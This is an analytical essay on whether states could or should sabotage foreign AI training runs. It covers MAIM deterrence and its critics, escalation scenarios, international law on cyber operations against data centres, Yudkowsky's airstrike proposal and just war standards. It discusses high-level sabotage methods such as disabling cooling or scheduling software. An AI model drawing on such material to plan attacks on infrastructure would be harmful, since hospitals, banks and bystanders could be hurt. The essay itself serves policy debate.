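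Sabotage in a third country could also harm many people who have no part in the project. A data centre in Johor may serve Malaysian banks alongside American and Chinese companies, and the strikes on Amazon and Yandex stopped everyday services over a wide area. If the operator depends on American chips, a threat to withhold its next delivery might make it give way without an attack.

Even a threat can discourage investment. Iran has threatened the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi, and CFR notes that the project is reportedly under review.

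Analysts disagree about how vulnerable a major power's project would be. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue that a country could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere, or put the chips underground. In a reply posted under their essay, a *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author maintains that states can cripple any project that needs a vast concentration of chips, and that all large-scale development today needs one. The co-author also wants governments to keep such projects vulnerable, for example by agreeing not to harden their data centres.

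A dispersed run would be much harder to stop. If a developer spread a run over 130 small sites and lost 13 of them, the run would slow by about a tenth. Each site would hold its own copy of the model, so any site still running could supply a copy to the others. MIRI adds that the sites might use different hardware and have different owners, who could switch their machines off before an attack reached them. But dispersal wastes much of the computation in a very large run, as Rahman found, so a developer that dispersed its run for fear of sabotage could lose speed even if nobody attacked.

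A state can also surround a project with guards and air defences and cut it off from outside networks. Natanz had these protections, and Stuxnet still got in. But American planning for that operation reportedly began in 2006, about three years before Iran lost the 1,000 centrifuges. Natanz was a permanent plant, so the attackers could spend years preparing. A 100-day training run would end long before such an operation was ready, unless the attacker already had access or AI greatly shortened the preparation.

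## Would the threat of sabotage deter, or start a conflict?

A government that could only delay a rival's training run might still hope that the threat of sabotage would deter the rival from starting one. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on this kind of deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers.

### The case for MAIM

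Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that states would fear a rival that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival might invent weapons that made nuclear deterrence useless, or it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten other states' survival, so they expect that no major power would wait to see which happened.

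They also think sabotage is feasible. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that frontier projects use data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and that security at most AI companies is lax. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A state has little reason to start a bid for dominance that its rivals would probably wreck.

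Such a standoff could easily go wrong, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to make it more stable. States would tell one another which projects they could not tolerate and how they would respond, starting with covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and only later strikes on data centres. They would build data centres in remote places so that an attack would kill fewer people. They would also open them to inspection so that states did not have to rely on spying alone.

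Hendrycks and colleagues say they are describing a situation and are not calling for attacks. But deliberately keeping data centres exposed to attack is a policy, and Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs prediction and recommendation. A defender of MAIM, commenting on their essay, conceded that the paper could have been clearer.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts numbers on the prediction, using the case of China threatening an American project. China would have to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence, which Delaney thinks 70 per cent likely. It would then have to attack and delay the project by at least six months (60 per cent), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). The chance of all three is:

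0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent

The same figures, which are one analyst's guesses, imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. By these estimates, successful deterrence is only one and a half times as likely as such a confrontation.

### Seven conditions for deterrence

In April 2025 MIRI tested MAIM against seven conditions for successful deterrence. A red line here is the act that would trigger an attack.

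| Condition | MIRI's view of MAIM |
|---|---|
| Nobody can build superintelligence without crossing the red line | Doubtful, because ordinary progress leads towards it |
| Rivals can see when someone crosses it | Fails, because even developers struggle to predict what a new model can do |
| Everyone knows where it is | Fails, because *Superintelligence Strategy* does not define it precisely |
| Rivals are able to carry out the threat | Doubtful, because sabotage probably only delays a project |
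| Rivals are willing to carry it out | Doubtful for open attacks, though gradual escalation could show resolve |
| The threatened loss outweighs the possible gain | Fails if the only loss is a delay |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Uncertain, because fear could make leaders either cautious or reckless |

Hendrycks has suggested a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without human help. MIRI objects that this leaves almost no margin. A company could legally run a large fleet of AI programmers and then switch it to AI research, and some researchers think AI would then advance too quickly for a rival to notice and stop it.

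If the red line were earlier and based on what a model can do, nearly every new frontier model would come close to it, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. A developer could also approach the line in small steps. If AI systems did half of a company's research one year, 60 per cent the next and 70 per cent the year after, a rival would struggle to say which increase justified an attack.

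Inspections would make the red line easier to monitor, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular because the threat works only if rivals can monitor the red line, and they need inspections to do that. A state could instead back its demand by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as a rival's other industries, but MIRI considers such a demand unprecedented and expects states to resist it.

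MAIM relies mainly on deterrence by denial, which means convincing a rival that its project will fail. Because developers can usually restart, denial may be too weak when success would be worth so much. A government that cared only about its expected gain, and valued success at 50 times the cost of the project, would go ahead unless sabotage had more than a 98 per cent chance of stopping the project for good. Real leaders are often more cautious, as MIRI acknowledges, and might abandon a project that was merely likely to fail. If they did not, the state threatening sabotage would have to threaten things beyond the project, such as the power grid. This is called deterrence by punishment, and it is more likely than denial to start a war.

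MIRI would therefore put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could detect either well before a dangerous model existed. This would delay some of AI's benefits for everyone, and the result would look much like the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Who would dare to attack?

Three analysts at the American research institute RAND also criticised MAIM in 2025, fearing "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr restates their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The analysts argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. They also argued that a state that expected an attack might hurry to finish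 first, since a superintelligence could protect it.

The number of targets matters less if a project depends on one enormous data centre, as some do today. Mazarr's comparison with the Cold War is harder to answer. Each superpower could still retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither had much to gain by striking first. Under MAIM, a state has to strike first, before its rival finishes its project.

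The threat of retaliation can also deter a state from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of a nuclear response. They might also find it safer to steal the finished model, which the same weak security that makes an American project easy to sabotage could allow.

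Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each continues its own research and hides, disperses and defends its data centres. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient. This advice is incompatible with MAIM, which requires countries to leave their AI projects exposed to sabotage.

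Mazarr and MIRI reject MAIM for nearly opposite reasons. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without any single advance that would let one country dominate. MIRI worries that the decisive stage could be too fast to interrupt. If Mazarr is right, governments have less reason to attack, but if MIRI is right, a promise not to attack could leave a country unable to respond during that stage.

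Better defences could also make an attack more violent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

### What the defenders of MAIM reply

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to these critics in September 2025, arguing that deterrence does not need a precise red line. American generals have suggested they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. This answers the demand for precision well but the problem of monitoring less well, because a blackout is obvious to everyone, while a company can automate its research in secret.

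They say that in most projections an intelligence recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. If it were faster, states could use inspections to agree on earlier limits. This fallback is close to MIRI's proposal, but it requires inspections to be in place before the emergency.

Critics also doubted that a threat would dissuade a determined state. The RAND analysts argued that giving up a project leaves a government about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so it might as well try to build it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if the state goes ahead. The state would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and it might choose less risky methods to avoid an attack. If it refused inspections and fortified its data centres, others would have clear evidence of its intentions. These benefits amount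 to slowing a rival down, a more modest aim than deterring it. A government might also fortify its data centres simply because it had been threatened.

They answer Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with nuclear deterrence more convincingly. MAIM does not depend on surviving a first strike or knowing who launched it, because a state would attack to stop a project, not to retaliate. Sabotage can ruin a training run even if the saboteur stays anonymous.

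But anonymity undermines another part of the plan. Hendrycks and Khoja want early, limited sabotage to signal "rising discomfort" and a willingness to go further. An anonymous attack can't send that signal, and the victim might blame the wrong country. A state that claims responsibility gives a clear warning but makes it harder for the victim's leaders to let the matter drop.

Hendrycks and Khoja's broadest reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create, including the poor visibility that AI Frontiers described. They are right that states could panic and attack even without a doctrine. But a government still chooses how to prepare, and Mazarr's proposal is an alternative to both MAIM and an unmanaged race. Hendrycks and Khoja show that planned escalation would probably be safer than improvised attacks, but not that it would be safer than a mutual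 promise of restraint.

Barnett and Scher take a middle position. They think such a standoff could be stable if each side could see and sabotage the other's work well enough, and that governments could improve both abilities. But a rival may see preparations for sabotage as preparations for war.

### An exercise in stopping China

The argument came closer to government planning in August 2026, when CNAS published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect rivalry between the United States and China. The report defines AGI as AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote it, and one of his nine recommendations is that American policymakers hold an exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, they might act to keep China from building AGI.

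*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes discussed how a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack. A cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation, according to the article. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that Stokes also considered bombing data centres, but called it the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

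Headlines soon recast the exercise as a plan of attack. Examples include *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) and *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents.

*“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese news site Guancha, described a US think tank's proposal to attack Chinese data centers as "extremely reckless." The phrase echoed the American military analyst William Hartung, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers. In the commentary, which was not an official Chinese response, Guancha acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said that discussing strikes so openly poisoned the atmosphere.

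Guancha also reported that Stokes wanted the Defense Department and the National Security Agency to start working out what intelligence would justify such action. It makes sense to ask that before a crisis, and an exercise might show American leaders how little they would know. But AGI is a poor trigger. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that threatening sabotage at a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not effectively shape a rival's expectations. Stokes's own analysis for CNAS also weakens the case for attacking, since it concludes that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and might not emerge at an observable moment.

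Chinese fears may be growing as well. In February 2026 Mazarr judged that Chinese experts did not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching. By September, China's state security minister was warning that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, according to Gunitsky (2026), in *We’re all going to die?*

### Countries that cannot strike back

Most of this debate concerns the United States and China. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) has the same focus, and MIRI does not analyze cases where the two sides are unevenly matched. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss small pariah states mainly as places that should be kept from getting advanced AI.

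Suppose Washington threatened to disable a data centre in Brazil. Brazil has no nuclear weapons and would find it hard to do comparable damage to American AI projects. The threat would be one-sided coercion, and Washington would have much less reason to fear the retaliation that makes it careful with China. American leaders could act on thinner evidence, so a weak country would be more likely to be sabotaged because of a false alarm.

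Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, which is a one-sided case. American and Israeli aircraft bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes damaged the programme, but Iran then suspended cooperation with international inspectors, and the attackers could no longer monitor part of it. A weaker state may also retaliate against targets within its reach. Iran, which could not bomb data centres in Virginia, hit Amazon's in the UAE and Bahrain in 2026.

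Coercion sometimes succeeds without starting a war. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was secretly building with North Korean help. Because Israel stayed silent and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor, Syria's president could avoid retaliating without admitting a humiliation. The reactor was never rebuilt, and no war followed. A small, deniable attack on an isolated country may work, but an attack on a data centre would be hard to keep quiet if it stopped a whole city's payments.

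A threatened country can also look for a protector. In 1962, a year after an American-backed invasion failed, Cuba accepted Soviet nuclear missiles, partly to deter another attempt. The missiles led to the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War. A country that feared sabotage today could invite Chinese engineers to run its data centre, or buy Chinese air defences to guard it. An attacker would then risk killing Chinese citizens.

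A country can most easily find a protector when the major powers are rivals, as they remain under MAIM. If the United States and China enforced a common limit together, a country that rejected it would have few potential protectors. It might hide its work instead, as Iraq did after Israel bombed Osirak. A protector could also ease tensions by insisting on inspections in return for its help.

Russia fits neither group because it has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry. It could retaliate against an attack but has little hope of winning the race. Delaney thinks this may give Russia more reason than China has to sabotage others. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that such a country might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China to tolerate each other's projects would not remove that danger.

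### From a false alarm to a clash

Suppose the United States and China have each promised to disable any secret attempt at intelligence recursion. A Chinese company rents 20,000 chips in Johor, Malaysia, to train a system that recommends videos. American analysts see only the building, its power use and the tenant's name, and suspect a hidden research project.

The US government asks Malaysia for access. The tenant objects, citing Chinese secrecy rules, and the operator stalls. The analysts become more confident, though they have learned nothing about what the chips are computing.

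American hackers then shut down the cooling, expecting to halt the work for a few days. A fire breaks out and kills two Chinese engineers. Washington says nothing, hoping that silence will help Beijing avoid responding, as it helped Syria. But Beijing suspects the start of a campaign against Chinese AI and disables an American company's data centre nearby, which Chinese leaders consider proportionate. American leaders still believe their original suspicion, although the work they interrupted was on a video recommendation system. They conclude that China is protecting a secret project and attack a data centre in Inner Mongolia, bringing the two countries into direct conflict.

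Leaders could stop at any of these points. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. Many Chinese people believed the attack was deliberate, and crowds besieged American diplomatic buildings. President Clinton apologised, the United States paid compensation, and the crisis passed. The AI incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could help defuse a crisis in the same way, if the attacker was willing to admit what it had done.

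The Johor story has five steps: an attack based on a false suspicion, the deaths, China's retaliation, the American attack inside China, and a military response to that. If each step were as likely as not to follow from the one before, a false accusation would lead to the last step about 3 per cent of the time. With ten independent false accusations, the chance that at least one would lead there is about 27 per cent. Governments that watched only a handful of enormous projects might go years without making ten such mistakes, but to enforce a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP they would have to judge far more sites, many of them in countries whose denials they could ignore with little fear of the consequences.

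## Can a cyber operation against an unlicensed training run be lawful or justified?

Suppose Brazil stays outside a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A Brazilian company openly starts a 100-day training run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 2,900 H100s in a data centre near São Paulo, and sanctions do not stop it. On day 30, American hackers acting for the treaty's members break into the building's control system and turn off the cooling. The chips shut down before they overheat, and the operator needs two weeks to get them running again.

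Governments agree that international law applies to cyber operations but often disagree about what it forbids. By early 2026, 17 NATO members had published their own views, according to ComplexDiscovery, and ten more relied only on a joint EU declaration.

### Was it a use of force?

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using or threatening force against one another. Many governments decide whether a cyber operation counts as force by looking at its scale and effects. This test comes from the Tallinn Manual, a guide that legal experts wrote for a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. Under Australia's version, which the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Use of force* reproduces, a cyber operation counts as force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical operation that does. Hacking that burned down the data centre hosting a training run would easily count, because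 a bomb could cause the same damage.

Michael Schmitt, who led the work on the manual, has proposed factors for judging less obvious cases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace*, he considers physical harm to people or property enough by itself to make an operation a use of force, and minor inconvenience never enough. Between those extremes, his factors include how soon the consequences appear. An operation that idled chips for two weeks without breaking anything would probably not be a use of force. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen take a similar view of most cyber sabotage in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, a 2024 analysis of operations against Chinese AI development.

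Some governments define force more broadly. France said in 2019 that a cyber operation without physical effects might be force, and the Netherlands has said the same of one that causes very serious financial damage. An operation against a training run could therefore count as force if it also stopped a large bank that used the same building. A UN working group could have settled the question in 2025, after five years of talks, but it removed a sentence on when a cyber operation amounts to force because of objections, according to The National (2026).

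The hackers might also cause more damage than they planned. If the cooling failure started a serious fire, the operation would look much more like force, and Brazil might claim a right to strike back. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 03* explains that most lawyers accept self-defence only against an "armed attack", meaning sufficiently grave force. The United States takes the minority view that any unlawful force may be enough, so it would struggle to deny Brazil that right.

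### Sovereignty and intervention

A cyber operation that falls short of a use of force can still breach Brazil's sovereignty. States have not agreed on when a remote operation does so (Cyber Law Toolkit, *Scenario 20*). *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts their positions into three groups. France and the African Union treat any unauthorised access to a computer system as a violation. Most Western states look for physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is yet a separate rule in cyberspace, and the United States has avoided a clear position.

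Brazil's view is close to the French one. It said in 2021 that even intercepting another country's telecommunications violates that country's sovereignty. Two weeks without working chips would probably count as lost functionality, so most Western states would also consider the operation a breach. The Americans would avoid a breach only under the British position, but Kurosaki points out that states which keep their freedom to enter foreign networks have a weaker complaint when someone steals or corrupts their own AI models. If Washington said that disabling a data centre in São Paulo broke no rule, Beijing could say the same about disabling one in Virginia.

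As a leader of the coalition, China would find the operation even harder to defend. It has promoted "cyber sovereignty" for years and added "digital sovereignty" in July 2026, according to *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

Brazil could also invoke the Nicaragua judgment's ban on coercive intervention. It never accepted the training limit, so it can argue that its AI policy is still its own to decide. Corn and Jensen think coercion depends on what the attacker intends to achieve, and the Americans intend to make Brazil abandon a project. The Americans could reply that they only switched off some machines and demanded nothing. But Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) holds that coercion can occur without an explicit demand or an intention to compel. Warning Brazil to stop or lose its data centre would be fairer,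 but it would make the coercion easier to prove.

Corn and Jensen conclude that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, and that a carefully designed operation might break none. Their argument mainly concerns corrupting an AI system's training data. It is much weaker for an operation that shuts down a whole data centre to stop a national project.

### Does the coalition have a defence?

The coalition might call the operation a countermeasure, which is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that answers another state's breach. This defence would be promising if Brazil had joined the treaty and cheated, but Brazil never consented to the treaty and so cannot have broken it. The coalition would have to find another breach, such as a failure to prevent serious harm abroad, which was the issue in the 1941 case about Canadian smelter fumes. It would then need to show that this run posed a serious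 risk.

States also disagree about who may take countermeasures. Traditionally, only the injured state may take them, but Estonia argued in 2019 that other states should be able to help the injured state. *States' Discourse on Countermeasures in Cyberspace* (Delerue, 2025) describes renewed interest in the question since then. If the hacking was unlawful, Brazil could take countermeasures of its own against the United States. According to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*, South Korea has argued that victims may need countermeasures because attackers in cyberspace can stay anonymous.

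A state can plead necessity even if Brazil has done nothing wrong. *The plea of necessity: an oft overlooked response option to hostile cyber operations* explains that a state may use this plea when breaking a rule is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967, for example, Britain bombed the wreck of the Liberian-registered tanker *Torrey Canyon*, just outside British waters, to burn off oil that threatened its coast. No government protested, and UN legal experts later cited the bombing as a case of necessity.

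The danger from a training run is much harder to establish than the danger from an oil slick. The Czech Republic's 2024 position, quoted in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity*, allows a plea of necessity only in exceptional cases, when a state has no other real option and the peril is clearly established. Hungary argued that environmental dangers had forced it to abandon a dam project on the Danube, but in 1997 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) rejected this argument because the dangers were too uncertain. The court added that a distant danger could still count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable. A judge might therefore accept the plea if sure that the run would lead to human extinction, but would probably reject it if experts disagreed.

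Under France's 2019 position, as reported by the Cyber Law Toolkit, measures justified by necessity must also remain peaceful and must not seriously harm a vital interest of the target state. Turning off 2,900 chips might satisfy that last condition, but turning off a hospital network would not.

Self-defence is even less likely to justify the operation. After British forces destroyed the American steamer *Caroline* in 1837, the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Many states now accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but Brazil is not preparing to attack anyone. Corn and Jensen think even China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack on the United States. If the coalition could treat a possible future accident as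 an armed attack, other states could use the same reasoning to justify operations against a virus laboratory or a nuclear power station.

Brazil's consent would remove most of these problems, but its government knows about the run and allows it. If the company had hidden the run from the government, Brazil could ask the United States to help shut it down.

The UN Security Council could authorise the operation without Brazil's consent if it found that the run threatened international peace. Article 41 of the Charter lets the Council order measures short of force, including the interruption of "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". The Council could therefore tell states to cut the data centre's connections, or authorise a network attack, without approving an airstrike. Such a mandate would be new, and any permanent member could veto it.

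### What the Council decided about Osirak

The closest precedent is unfavourable to the coalition. Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter, said Iraq was entitled to redress, and told Israel to refrain from further attacks "or threats thereof". It also affirmed the right of every state, especially developing countries, to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes.

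The coalition could point to two differences. First, Israel dropped bombs, while the Americans only turned off a cooling system. Second, Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency had testified that its inspections there were satisfactory, while nobody has inspected the run in São Paulo. But the Council did not say that an attack would have been lawful without inspections, and Brazil has not broken a promise to allow them.

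The UN Charter bans threats of force as well as its use, which matters for any plan that relies on deterrence. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. A coalition that announced it would bomb data centres in non-member countries might therefore break the Charter by the announcement alone. A threat to disable chips without physical damage would probably not break this ban, though it could still be unlawful intervention.

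### Yudkowsky's proposal

An act can be unlawful and still morally justified, and the best-known argument for attacking data centres is mainly moral. It comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty. In a March 2023 essay in TIME, he argued that building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone on Earth.

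Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. The limit on computing power would fall as training methods improved. He argued that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster of AI chips, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". In his view, they should accept some risk of nuclear war to reduce the risk from large training runs.

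Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. In additions over the next two days, Yudkowsky said he meant that members should be willing to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if the host government threatened nuclear retaliation. He supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He accepted that most treaties bind only those who sign them, and called his proposal extraordinary. He cited the strike on Osirak as a precedent and said that without it Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Historians of Iraq's programme dispute that claim.

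He also defended being so explicit. He wrote that any law ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose a treaty should admit that enforcing it could mean sanctions that starve families or a war that kills people. But he distinguished lawful force from private violence. In his April 2026 essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argued that force should be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". He argued, for instance, that if North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, diplomats should first explain how frightened other countries were and tell it to shut the site down. The treaty's members should destroy the site only if that failed.

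His reasoning depends on the danger being global. A superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people everywhere, so neither a national ban nor an attack on one company while its competitors carried on would protect anyone. Only a rule that covered every country could work, and he thinks countries would be more likely to obey it if they knew in advance what would happen if they broke it. On his premises, a two-week shutdown in São Paulo would be very mild enforcement.

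People can support strong limits without sharing his near-certainty. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments already take strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against risks hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. But governments usually impose those precautions on companies in their own countries, and do not sabotage a neighbour's reactor because its safety standards are lower.

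### Standards for preventive force

Philosophers of war ask whether a government has a just cause, good evidence and rightful authority, and whether force is a last resort, likely to succeed and proportionate to the danger. They also distinguish pre-emption, which stops an attack that is about to happen, from prevention, which removes a more distant threat. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer allowed early attacks only against an enemy that clearly intended to do harm, was actively preparing to do it, and would become much more dangerous if left alone.

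Brazil does not intend to harm anyone, so the operation fails Walzer's test. The operation's defenders can reply that bystanders may stop a driver whose brakes have failed, even though the driver means no harm. The comparison works if the car is heading for a crowd, but a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is probably much less dangerous than that, since developers had trained dozens of models above the treaty's limit by mid-2025 without causing a catastrophe. Supporters of the limit answer that nobody knows which run will be the first dangerous one, so the limit must be well below the level at which runs become dangerous. That is a good argument for a cautious limit, but it also means that most runs the coalition attacked would have been harmless.

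The evidence the coalition needs depends on what it is trying to prove. Brazil has announced the run, so the coalition knows how large it is but not whether it is dangerous. With a clandestine run, both would be uncertain. Yudkowsky argues that waiting for proof that a superintelligence is dangerous could mean acting too late. A government can still look for partial evidence, such as dangerous abilities found in tests of unfinished models or signs that the developer has automated its research.

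Last resort means first trying the measures that could work in time. It does not require waiting for every sanction to fail, because the training run would finish first. The coalition could offer Brazil the exception it might have granted a member, pay for an independent safety test, or ask Brazil to pause training while inspectors visited. If Brazil refused all three with 70 days of training left, the case for disruption would be stronger than if the Americans had gone straight from sanctions to hacking.

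The operation's chance of success also depends on its aim. Two weeks of disruption will not end the project while the developer still has its chips and saved copies of the model. But it could allow a last round of talks, or show other governments that the coalition will enforce its limit. In the second case, the coalition would be harming Brazil partly to deter other countries, which is harder to justify than harming it to stop a danger it created.

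Because Yudkowsky distinguishes lawful from unlawful force, the coalition's authority to act is particularly important. Force is not lawful merely because a state uses it, and the coalition has no general legal power over a country that never joined. A reader of his 2026 essay objected that states can also use violence unpredictably, so an official enforcer is not necessarily fair. Supporters can reply that the Security Council may be deadlocked while the danger grows. A deadlock might excuse acting without the Council in an extreme emergency, but the coalition would still need some outside check on its judgement.

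### Hospitals and banks in the same building

The São Paulo data centre may also hold a hospital group's records and process a bank's payments. An attack on computers can harm patients even if it damages no medical equipment. In June 2024, criminals attacked the computer systems of Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for hospitals in London. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 appointments, and one hospital trust later found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

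In wartime, attackers may target only military objectives, and the civilian harm they expect must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Shared data centres make both rules hard to apply. The Intercept (2026) reports that Google serves the Pentagon partly through its ordinary public cloud, so an outsider may not know whether a server holds military or civilian data. A commercial training run is normally a civilian object, and the outbreak of war alone would not make it a lawful target.

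Many philosophers think an attacker may harm bystanders if the attacker does not intend the harm, tries to prevent it and has a good enough reason to accept the harm that remains. Suppose a building houses both a hospital's servers and the AI chips used for unlicensed training. Hackers who turned off its cooling would stop both, even if they didn't want to harm patients. They could instead disable the software that assigns work to the chips. If they could not stop the chips without stopping the hospital's servers, they should expect to justify any deaths that followed.

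The coalition could argue that the developer endangered the patients by sharing a building with a hospital. That criticism would be fair if the developer chose the building as a shield, but the patients had no say in that choice, and the developer may have rented space there simply because it was available.

### An enforcer that trains larger models

A state's bad record does not by itself make it wrong for that state to prevent harm, just as a thief may still stop a murder. If the United States disabled an unlicensed training run while American companies were training models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Brazil could call this hypocrisy. But if the danger is real, people in Kenya have the same interest in having the run stopped, whoever stops it.

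But the enforcer's conduct is evidence of its motives. A government that thought a run of 10²⁵ FLOP might kill everyone would not allow runs ten times larger at home, unless it had good reason to think its own were safer. If it allows them without such a reason, it might be protecting its lead instead. It would also have ignored an obvious alternative to attacking Brazil, which is to stop its own companies and ask Brazil to do the same.

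The Security Council took a similar inconsistency into account in 1981, when it noted that Israel had not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and called on it to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. Yudkowsky's proposal would meet this objection because it binds every government, and he says that China would need to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. The proposal therefore does not support an American attack while American companies continue training.

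### When the risk falls from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent

A rough calculation shows how much depends on the believed risk:

expected lives saved = chance that the run causes extinction × chance that the attack prevents it × world population

Suppose the attack has a one in ten chance of preventing a catastrophe, since the developer could restart or another country could build the same AI. Suppose it also has a 1 per cent chance of drawing in a nuclear power and starting a war that kills 100 million people. The expected cost of that war is 1 million lives. With about 8 billion people in the world, the figures are:

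| Believed risk from this run | Expected lives saved | Expected deaths from war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 80 million | 1 million |
| 1 per cent | 8 million | 1 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 800,000 | 1 million |

On these assumptions, the attack is worthwhile only if the risk is above about one in 800. Even at a risk of 1 per cent, it would do more harm than good if its chance of preventing the catastrophe were one in 100 instead of one in ten, because the expected benefit would fall to 800,000 lives.

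The familiar 10 per cent estimates also concern advanced AI as a whole, not a single training run. If 100 equally dangerous runs together created a 10 per cent risk, each would add only about 0.1 per cent. The coalition could reply that letting Brazil break the limit would encourage others to do the same, so the choice is between keeping the limit and losing it. To support that reply, it would need evidence that other countries would follow Brazil and that milder penalties would not deter them.

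Comparing expected deaths alone would also permit too many attacks. An attack that carried no risk of war but was expected to kill 20 hospital patients would pass the test if the run had a one in 40 million chance of causing extinction. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably, so a government could justify almost any attack by choosing a slightly higher figure. The test therefore also needs a minimum standard of evidence. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the catastrophic risks of AI, and an enforcer that overlooked this risk would underestimate the expected harm of acting.

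If there were good evidence of a 10 per cent risk from this particular run, there would be a strong moral case for a brief shutdown that spared the hospital, even if it was unlawful. If the risk were 0.1 per cent, refusing to sell Brazil chips and pressing it to accept inspections would be much easier to defend than a shutdown.

### Making such an operation more defensible

Before acting, the coalition could show its evidence to an independent panel that included experts from countries outside the treaty. Intelligence agencies would resist revealing their methods, but panel members could examine secret material in confidence and publish only their conclusions. The political theorists Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane proposed a similar check on preventive force in 2004. Under their proposal, governments would present their case to other states beforehand and accept an impartial review afterwards,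 with penalties if their claims proved false.

A warning would give Brazil a last chance to pause the training run and give the hospital time to move its records. The developer could also use that time to copy the model, but a copy is of limited use without another 2,900 chips. The coalition could announce a deadline without revealing how it planned to enter the network, but the operator might still disconnect its systems and make the attack impossible.

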